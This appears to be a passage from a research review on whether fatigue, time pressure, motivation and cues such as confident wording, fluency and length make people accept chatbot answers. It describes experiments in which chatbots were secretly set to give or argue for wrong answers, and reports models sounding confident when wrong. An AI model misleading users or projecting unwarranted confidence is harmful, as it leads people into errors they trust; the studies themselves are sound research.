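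An older explanation of why tired people might be easy to persuade is ego depletion, a theory psychologists introduced in 1998. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. On this view, arguing against a message takes self-control because people have to recall contrary information and apply it.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, gave participants a first task designed either to use up self-control or to leave it intact. Everyone then read a message supporting a policy they were inclined to oppose. The people who had used up their self-control resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were specious. Edward Burkley argued in 2008 that resisting persuasion in turn uses up self-control. Other experiments cited in *Sticky anchor hypothesis* (Banker, 2017) linked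 depleted self-control to greater susceptibility to social influence.

Depletion might affect certainty as well as opinions. The marketing research magazine Quirk's reports three experiments in which depleted and undepleted people looked at advertisements for a cracker snack and toothpaste. The two groups formed similar opinions of the products, but the depleted people felt they had been more thorough and were more certain of their views.

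All of this work assumes that a demanding task weakens self-control afterwards. Kathleen Vohs, who had defended ego-depletion theory against earlier critics, led a test of that assumption with 3,531 people at 36 laboratories (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*). Her team asked specialists in depletion to help choose the tasks. At some laboratories, participants crossed out letters in a text under easy or demanding rules, then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. At the others, they wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions, then answered questions that required careful estimation.

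Depleted participants did worse by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen undepleted one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.3 standard deviations, the size the researchers had specified for the comparison.

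The planned analysis excluded 30% of the participants, many of them for making too many errors in the letter task. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny (d = 0.08).

These laboratories' results removed much of the reason to expect the effect Wheeler and colleagues found, though they did not directly refute it because the laboratories did not measure persuasion. If a demanding task barely affects self-control a few minutes later, it is hard to see why it would leave people unable to argue with a message. The results also weaken the suggestion that sleep-deprived students took more advice because they had run out of self-control.

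The ELM can explain the same finding without assuming a limited resource, because a tiring task could disrupt people's objections to weak arguments just as distraction does. So the failure of ego depletion shows that a few minutes of crossing out letters is a poor test of whether tiredness makes people easier to persuade, not that tired people can resist persuasion as well as anyone else.

In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue. This might mean that the tasks weaken self-control only when they tire people. But the researchers did not randomly assign fatigue, and people who felt more tired may have differed in other ways, such as how much they disliked the tasks.

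### Long hours of mental work

A working day lasts much longer than a laboratory task, so it might have effects that ego-depletion experiments miss. Researchers call the supposed decline in people's judgment after many decisions "decision fatigue". Engle-Friedman and colleagues mention an often-cited example in which judges granted 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including one that analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, their forecasts became less accurate and they relied more on shortcuts.

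Patterns like these have other possible explanations. Judges may hear weaker cases later in a session, and analysts may leave the companies they know least until last. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that most of the evidence for decision fatigue comes from looking back at sequences of decisions without a preregistered analysis plan. They tested for decision fatigue in detailed records from a national medical advice phone line and found no evidence of it.

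The evidence on long mental work is weaker and more contradictory than the evidence on sleep loss. It is also less relevant to persuasion, because these studies examine how well people make their own decisions. An analyst who falls back on shortcuts might accept a chatbot's forecast more readily, or might ignore it and repeat last quarter's figure.

### Time of day

Performance also depends on the time of day. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) review evidence for the synchrony effect, in which morning people do better in the morning and evening people do better later in the day. The effect is most reliable for people with a strong preference and for tasks that require careful analysis or ignoring distractions. Checking a persuasive answer for what it leaves out requires careful analysis.

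In *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change*, Martin and Martin gave 220 people either strong or weak arguments against their existing views, at a good or a bad time of day for them. People processed the message more systematically and changed their attitudes more at their best time of day. A bad time of day, like distraction, can make people harder to persuade.

Age may matter too. In an advertising experiment, older adults responded to the strength of the arguments in the morning, their best time of day, but in the afternoon they responded more to whether the picture suited the product. Younger adults relied mainly on argument strength at both times.

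The evidence for synchrony is fairly broad for attention and memory but thin for persuasion. Synchrony also makes time of day a poor guide to who needs protection, since someone asking a chatbot about savings late at night might be a night owl at their sharpest. The case is clearer at 3 a.m., when people generally put less mental effort into tasks than at 10 a.m., according to *Thoughtful days and valenced nights*.

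### Tired people and automated advice

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that makes people tired and then has a chatbot advise or persuade them. The closest experiments involve simpler automated aids, and they give little support to the common assumption that fatigue makes users rely too much on such aids. That assumption appears in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023), for example, which lists fatigue among the things that worsen complacency about automation.

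Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and periodically searched sonar images, using software that highlighted possible targets but was sometimes wrong. They accepted 27% of its wrong cues when they were fresh, 21% at 1 a.m. and 23% the next morning. The data were too noisy to show whether this change was real, but there was no sign that tired operators became more credulous.

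The operators' trust in the software fell over the same period, but they went on using it much as before. How much tired users say they trust an AI system may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat its advice. The operators also became more confident in their false alarms, much like the unusually certain consumers in the ego-depletion experiments. Someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to look at a warning or check a source.

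A serious weakness of this experiment as a test of fatigue is that the tired sessions always came after the alert ones, so practice may have offset the effects of tiredness. The experiment also had no tired sessions without the software. Smith and colleagues think the operators' expertise is the most likely reason performance held up.

In another experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They worked one session by day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first, to control for practice. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who encountered it by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night.

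The sleepy students checked more of the relevant readings (97%, compared with 92% by day) and took longer over them. This required more effort, and they responded more slowly on a secondary task. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated by being careful. The numbers are small, but they run against the usual assumption.

A warning, which is a safeguard that depends on attention, may have contributed to this result. The experimenters told the students beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Every student got this warning, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. It does show that some people can still act on a warning after 20 hours awake, when checking is their job and the readings they need are a click away.

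We can only infer how these results, and those from the advisors in Häusser and colleagues' experiment, apply to chatbots. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) describes research in which people sometimes avoid algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgment and sometimes prefer it to advice from humans, depending on the task and their expertise. Sleep loss might therefore change the weight people give to a chatbot's advice by more or less than it changed the weight they gave to a stranger's guess.

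Unlike the distance advisors and the sonar software, a chatbot also gives reasons. Tired users could fail to notice bad reasons or to take in good ones. Someone at home asking about savings has no experimenter telling them to check the answer and no panel of readings to consult. The careful students at 4 a.m. were short of sleep but still motivated, while a tired chatbot user may well be unmotivated too.

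## How hurried and unmotivated users treat AI answers

Researchers have studied hurry and motivation, but not tiredness, by having people consult a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people. One imposed a time limit, and another gave people a reason to care about being right.

Participants attempted seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.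 It gave a short explanation in both cases.

### When the chatbot was wrong

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

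Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the reasoning, as they do with a calculator.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, consulting it when it was wrong lowered the chance of a right answer by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

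The experiment also recorded people's answers but not their thinking, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system can be sensible when it is usually more accurate than the user, and their participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% among those working alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

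### A 30-second limit

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. The table shows how often people in all three experiments followed the chatbot after consulting it.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
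| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The time limit did not make participants consult the chatbot more often or follow more of its wrong answers, although both should have risen if hurry makes people lean on AI. Hurried participants consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, and followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%. The limit did reduce accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it.

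One likely reason is that consulting the chatbot also took time. People had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. This could also explain why hurried people followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers. Outside the laboratory, people in a hurry may turn to a chatbot because it is the quickest option, and this experiment provides little evidence about them.

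The table's last column roughly measures scrutiny, because people who examine answers should follow right ones more often than wrong ones. Unhurried participants followed right answers 5.7 points more often than wrong ones, while hurried participants followed wrong answers slightly more often. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The puzzles also make it more likely, since a rushed person's first guess will often match the chatbot's wrong answer. Still, hurry might make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones without making them follow more answers overall.

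When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they reported that time pressure did increase surrender (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). This seems to contradict the second experiment, but the pooled analysis compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. With the time limit, the share who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. That leaves a rise of only about 4 points in the share who followed the chatbot, to 80%. (This is higher than the 72.3% in the table, so the two analyses must count puzzles differently, perhaps those on which time ran out.)

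Most of the reported increase in surrender therefore came from people who distrusted the chatbot but did not find the right answer themselves. A warning might likewise persuade a hurried user to reject a bad answer without giving them time to find a better one. Shaw and Nave suggest that confidence scores or signs of uncertainty might help users, but they did not test them.

### Hurried pathologists

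Time pressure seemed to have a different effect on medical specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated them again with an AI system's prediction on the screen. For half of the images, they had 10 seconds per image. The AI system was a real one that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

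Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. Reliance rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017). But wrong predictions overturned correct judgments equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In the overturned cases, estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. That gap could easily be chance, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

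Under time pressure, participants' average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 points with the AI's prediction, so relying more on the AI was not necessarily a mistake.

The rise in reliance is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the measure counts movement away from the AI's prediction as reliance too. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60%, and two weeks later the pathologist says 30%, the measure gives a reliance of 0.25. Estimates made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without AI, and probably more when people are rushed. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to measure that difference.

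If the rise is real, the effort needed to get advice may explain why hurry affected the pathologists and the puzzle-solvers differently. The pathologists could see the prediction at a glance, while the puzzle-solvers had to ask for an answer. A hurried user might therefore accept an AI summary that appears unasked at the top of a page but not bother to open a chatbot. People also rely on AI less when checking its recommendation takes less effort than doing the task themselves, according to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026).

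Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely less. By contrast, *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools as "robust". In its test of the measure, 20 people had one hour for a coding task and another 20 had four hours, and the paper treated higher scores in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure worked. This test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it cannot also be evidence that it does.

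*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a time limit does not always put people under pressure. The pressure depends on how much time people have compared with how much they need. Pathologists routinely make quick visual estimates, so 10 seconds may be less of a strain for them than 30 seconds is for someone who has to solve a puzzle and question a chatbot.

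### A demanding conversation before a decision

A conversation with a chatbot can itself use up attention. Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied this with 1,648 people in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. In the easy version, a chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the hard version, it described four options in terms of one another. For example, one musician performed twice as many shows as the first, and another earned half as much. People had to say which they preferred and memorise the details of the fourth. Participants found this version much more mentally demanding.

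The chatbot then presented an unrelated decision designed to reveal one of two biases. In a framing effect, the wording of a choice changes what people choose. Status quo bias is a preference for whichever option is described as the current one. Pilli and Nallur report that the demanding conversation did not change status quo bias but strengthened two of the three framing effects they tested. The framing effect in a choice between a safe and a risky plan rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages. The effect of an environmental appeal on the choice between public transport and a car rose from 0.23 to 0.57.

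These increases are less certain than the paper implies, because its confidence intervals appear too narrow. For the status quo decisions, its intervals are half as wide as those in a companion paper on the same data, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026). Each framing condition had only about 46 people. With groups that small, a direct comparison of the easy and demanding conversations gives a p-value of roughly 0.08 for the risky plan and 0.25 for the environmental appeal.

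The chatbot in these experiments also gave no advice, so the results do not show that a taxing conversation makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's recommendation. At most, they suggest that such a conversation can make people more sensitive to how a choice is worded.

### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether payment and feedback make people scrutinise a chatbot's answers more. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, which suggests they were more discerning.

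Even with pay and feedback, people followed most of the wrong answers. A wrong chatbot also did them at least as much harm:

| | No chatbot | Wrong chatbot | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 |

The difference between the two losses could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. But there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm. They seem to have made people better at solving the puzzles in general, and people who could solve a puzzle could then reject the chatbot's wrong answer to it.

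The same participants got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people that tempting answers were often wrong and that the chatbot was unreliable. An experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) offers some support for this. It varied whether people had AI advice and whether anything was at stake. The advice lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points without stakes and by 16.1 points with them, a difference well within chance (p = 0.58). Stakes reduced the extra confidence people gained from the advice by about a quarter, but this did not make them noticeably more accurate. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, which did not involve AI, also found that rewarding accuracy improved people's judgment only a little, while making them think fast harmed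 it more.

Reminding users that a decision matters may therefore achieve little unless they can also find out when the chatbot is wrong. People who ask about their savings already have plenty at stake, but they may not discover the exit fee until they leave the fund, possibly years later.

### Trust in AI and need for cognition

Trust in AI strongly predicted whether people followed the chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Trust also predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice in the second experiment, and the time limit did not noticeably change this.

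The results for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, are less consistent. In the first experiment, people high in this trait consulted the chatbot less and did better on the puzzles it got wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow its wrong answers (p = 0.41). In the second experiment, need for cognition did not significantly predict following the chatbot (p = 0.16). The trait may therefore protect people mainly by making them less likely to consult the chatbot.

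The pooled analysis did link higher need for cognition to resisting wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 0.46 per standard deviation for following them. But it again compared following a wrong answer with rejecting it and solving the puzzle, so the link may partly reflect skill at puzzles.

The evidence that need for cognition matters is stronger when an AI argues with people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI advisor argued for right or wrong answers in conversation, and participants in three of the experiments filled in a questionnaire about their susceptibility to persuasion. Of the traits it covered, low need for cognition was most clearly related to being persuaded. The questionnaire as a whole reliably predicted the advisor's success in only one of the three experiments, but it did so when the researchers combined all three. All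 these results are correlations, so a safeguard that lowered people's trust in AI or encouraged them to think more might not produce the same differences.

### Experts who stop listening

Mental effort can also lead people to ignore AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. People made an initial choice, read the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The advice was always sound, and nobody learned whether they had chosen well. The AI advised some participants on every decision but withheld advice from others on two of the first six.

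On the last two decisions, people who considered themselves financially skilled accepted 38% of the recommendations if the AI had always given advice and 53% if it had sometimes held back. For everyone else, the rates were 73% and 68%. The self-rated skilled users seem to have grown less receptive as they received more advice. When their own choice was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time at first and 41% later, though this decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

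Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's opinion with one's own. Each extra point of reported burden on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% lower odds of accepting advice. But in their analysis, burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points between the two groups of self-rated experts. People rated the burden only at the end, so their ratings may reflect how they felt about the advice rather than why they rejected it.

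Wolczynski and colleagues describe a stronger reaction outside the laboratory, in a field study of radiologists using AI tools. Radiologists in two of the three departments found the tools so demanding that they stopped considering the AI's output.

A busy expert who ignores AI avoids its mistakes but also misses its good advice. If evaluating advice wears experts down, a safeguard that asks them to evaluate each answer more carefully could make this worse. Someone who knows little about funds is probably more like the participants who accepted about 70% of the recommendations.

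### Do most people process AI answers peripherally?

People who worry about attention-dependent safeguards often assume that most people process AI output through the peripheral route. Hou (2025), in *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, appears to confirm this. Hou collected 11,942 comments about AI-generated rumours, such as a fake collapse of the Hanging Monastery, from Chinese video platforms and news sites, and classified 90.5% of them as peripheral.

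Comments are a poor measure of thought, because people rarely write down all the reasoning behind their reactions. Three quarters of the peripheral comments expressed emotion, often anger at whoever had made the fakes. "Should be severely punished, otherwise fake news for traffic will be everywhere" counted as peripheral, while "The penalty for rumor-mongering is too light" counted as central, although they make much the same point and only the first gives a reason. Many of the angry commenters also plainly knew that the rumour was false, so their comments can't show how it persuaded anyone.

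Hou acknowledges that people who post comments may be more emotional than those who only read, and that the study infers how people think from what they write. The two coders agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the categories consistently. Hou also suggests that the realism of AI content discourages careful thought, but the study could not test this because it had no comparison with less realistic or human-made rumours.

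Shaw and Nave's experiments provide a better test, since a right answer with a sound explanation is a stronger argument than a wrong one. Without a time limit, pay or feedback, people who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers only 6 to 13 points more often than its wrong ones. They evidently did not check the answers very closely. But people often chose not to consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, they consulted it and followed its answer on only about 42% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. With pay and feedback, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong answers widened to 34.5 points. How closely people check AI answers depends so much on the situation that a single figure for "most people" would mean little.

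Puzzles in an experiment also don't show how often people check answers in everyday life. Research on schoolwork comes closer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built, and that the size of the effect depended on their age and supervision. It interprets this as large-scale cognitive surrender, and contrasts it with calculators and spreadsheets, which saved time without the same loss of knowledge. Students who copied answers without checking them would show this pattern, but so might students who checked that the answers were right and still learned little from them. To measure checking directly, researchers would need to record what users do after reading an answer, such as opening a source or redoing a calculation.

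### Wrong answers and changed attitudes

Accepting a wrong answer to a puzzle is also different from changing an attitude. Most people have no opinion about the price of a ball in a puzzle and no reason to defend their first guess. They can enter the chatbot's answer without believing it and may forget it by the next day. Attitudes towards a policy, a product or a person are often tied to other beliefs, and people may defend them when challenged. The rise in confidence suggests that many participants did believe the chatbot's answers, but Shaw and Nave did not test whether those beliefs lasted or influenced later decisions.

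This limits how far the results apply. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, describes the findings as having "significant implications for anyone managing people". Managers who ask a chatbot to work out a budget may well copy a wrong figure, but the puzzles do not address whether a chatbot could change their opinion of an employee.

Advice about savings involves both kinds of influence. The exit fee is a fact the user could look up, so accepting a reply that omits it is like accepting a wrong puzzle answer. Whether the fund is a good place for the money is a matter of judgment, so the chatbot has to persuade the user.

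## Confidence, fluency and length as cues to trust

A chatbot's user often knows little about it beyond its name, so someone who does not weigh its arguments has to judge it mainly by how it writes. Confident wording, smooth prose and length could each act as a peripheral cue. The ELM predicts that these cues have more influence on people who are distracted or have little at stake. Researchers have mostly tested the cues without varying distraction or motivation, and the only experiments below that varied motivation did not involve AI.

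### Confident wording

Chatbots sound confident partly because people prefer it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human ratings that developers use to train models and found that raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty. They also found that models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

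The problem persists in newer models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, although it classed only 2.1% as assertive. Readers who do not examine the content may still trust an unhedged answer because they assume that any doubt would have been stated.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment that is often relevant to claims that confident AI text persuades people. In the experiment, 708 quiz takers were paired with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and another 180 worked alone. All of them answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. The persuaders chatted with their quiz takers about each question, arguing for the right answer on a random half and the wrong one on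 the rest. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

| | Worked alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when persuader argued for right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when persuader argued for wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders (p < 0.001). Claude was better at both helping and misleading people.

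Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the chats that might explain the gap. Claude used more "maximisers" (words such as "completely" and "totally") than human persuaders did, and quiz takers complied more when their persuaders used more of them. In a statistical model with five features of the text, maximisers accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage. The researchers suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by expressing more conviction.

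This link is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to use such words. The researchers acknowledge that maximisers may accompany some other persuasive feature of AI text. Agreement might also lead to maximisers, since a persuader could write "you're completely right" to someone who already agrees. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximisers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

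The quiz also did not vary motivation or distract anyone. All quiz takers had money at stake, and the researchers warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful. The quiz therefore did not test the prediction that distracted or unpaid people would be more swayed by Claude's conviction.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow its wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance did not fall like this after they resisted a human persuader in the same way. People who pay little attention might catch a chatbot's errors less often and so trust it for longer, but the study did not test this.

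*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that confident wording affects trust. The researchers showed 179 people AI answers that began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They varied the wording independently of whether the answer was right. For all three models tested, people's confidence in the answers fell clearly with each step down in expressed certainty.

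The experiment did not vary motivation or cognitive load, and asking people to rate each answer's reliability probably drew their attention to the wording. The results show that people can use expressed confidence as a guide, but not how much that confidence would sway someone who was skimming.

Tone may also matter less than content when people discuss a decision at some length. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preselected ranking, and then ranked them again. Adapting the AI's manner of speaking to each person's personality did not reliably change the rankings, but adapting its arguments to the person's circumstances and values raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%.

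This evidence about confidence is only indirect, because the style changes were meant to suit each person, not to make the AI sound surer. The researchers also did not vary motivation or cognitive load. People who have just ranked stocks and are discussing them are probably thinking about the arguments, in which case the ELM predicts that style matters less to them.

### Fluency and repetition

AI text is usually grammatical and well organised, and a chatbot may make the same point in its opening answer, its explanation and its summary. People process a statement more easily when they have seen it before, and they can mistake that ease for a sign that it is true, an effect psychologists call the illusion of truth.

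Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, tested whether motivation protects people from the effect of repetition on agreement. They showed students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, arguments for comprehensive exams. Half believed that their own university was considering the exams, and the other half believed that a distant university was. The students then rated their agreement with arguments they had just seen and with new ones. The first experiment had 39 participants and used a 7-point scale, and the second had 52 participants and used a 6-point scale.

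| | New arguments | Repeated arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, low stakes, all arguments | 3.78 | 4.57 | +0.79 |
| Experiment 1, high stakes, strong arguments | 4.32 | 5.17 | +0.85 |
| Experiment 1, high stakes, weak arguments | 3.34 | 3.20 | −0.14 |
| Experiment 2, low stakes, all arguments | 3.37 | 3.84 | +0.47 |
| Experiment 2, high stakes, strong arguments | 3.85 | 4.15 | +0.30 |
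| Experiment 2, high stakes, weak arguments | 3.11 | 3.21 | +0.10 |

Repetition increased agreement with both weak and strong arguments when the stakes were low, but only with strong ones when the stakes were high. A single repetition was enough, even though the students had seen each argument for only five or six seconds.

The ELM predicts this pattern, but the evidence is fragile. Both experiments were small, and the key interaction only just reached significance in each (p < 0.05). In the first, students with little at stake distinguished strong arguments from weak ones at least as well as the others did (a gap of 1.67 points compared with 1.47), so it is doubtful that they were thinking less. In the second, the gap was smaller when the stakes were low (0.49 compared with 0.84), as the researchers intended.

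Moons and colleagues also estimated the influence of careful thought (C) and of familiarity (F) in the second experiment, using two equations:

P(agree with a strong argument) = C + F × (1 − C)

P(agree with a weak argument) = F × (1 − C)

Higher stakes doubled the probability that a person responded to the quality of the argument, from 0.16 to 0.32. When quality played no part, people could still agree for other reasons, such as familiarity, and repetition raised the probability of this from 0.56 to 0.67.

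With these averages, repetition makes a student with little at stake 9.2 percentage points more likely to accept a weak argument, and a student with more at stake 7.5 points. Motivation would then reduce the effect of repetition by only about a fifth, although the average ratings suggest that motivation almost eliminated the effect. The experiments are better evidence that repetition sways uninterested people than that interested people resist it.

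Warning people about a claim may not remove the effect of repetition either. In earlier experiments that Moons and colleagues review, tags such as "Few people believe that" lowered belief overall, but repetition still made statements seem truer even when they had first appeared with a tag. A chatbot that repeats a rumour to debunk it could therefore make it more familiar.

None of these students read AI text, and repetition is only one source of fluency. Grammatical text can still be hard to read. In the quiz, Claude's sentences averaged 10.9 words and the human persuaders' 5.4, and Claude used far more difficult words. Liu and colleagues suggest that such complexity may signal expertise, which would be a different cue from ease of reading. Complex text could also keep a distracted reader from following the argument.

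### Length

Chatbots can easily produce long answers. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. Readers who do not evaluate an explanation may take its length as a sign of knowledge, much as people who give a message little thought may judge it by the number of arguments rather than their quality.

In the experiment on confident wording, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none.

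Long explanations did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is pure guessing. The models' internal confidence, which users could not see, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

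These results do not show that people used length as a cue without reading. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, and most participants knew too little about the topics to spot bad ones. On multiple-choice questions answered with help from GPT-3.5, participants scored 51%, while the model alone scored 52%. A careful reader who didn't know the topic might have been just as impressed by a longer explanation. The experiment did not vary motivation or cognitive load, so it cannot show whether length sways inattentive readers more than attentive ones.

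Length might also explain more of Claude's success in the quiz than conviction does. In the model with five features, word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points of Claude's advantage, over three times as much as maximisers. But the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 10.9). Claude wrote so much more than the human persuaders that the analysis probably could not separate the effect of length from other differences between them. Longer replies can also contain more facts, which may persuade people who do read them.

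Newer research on explanations in general is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two sets of problems and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It compared types of explanation, not levels of attention or motivation, so it does not show how distracted readers respond to length.

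### Having the model state its uncertainty

If confident wording makes people trust wrong answers, an obvious safeguard is to hedge the model's uncertain answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. Some participants saw half of the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", while others saw half begin with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All participants were free to look things up.

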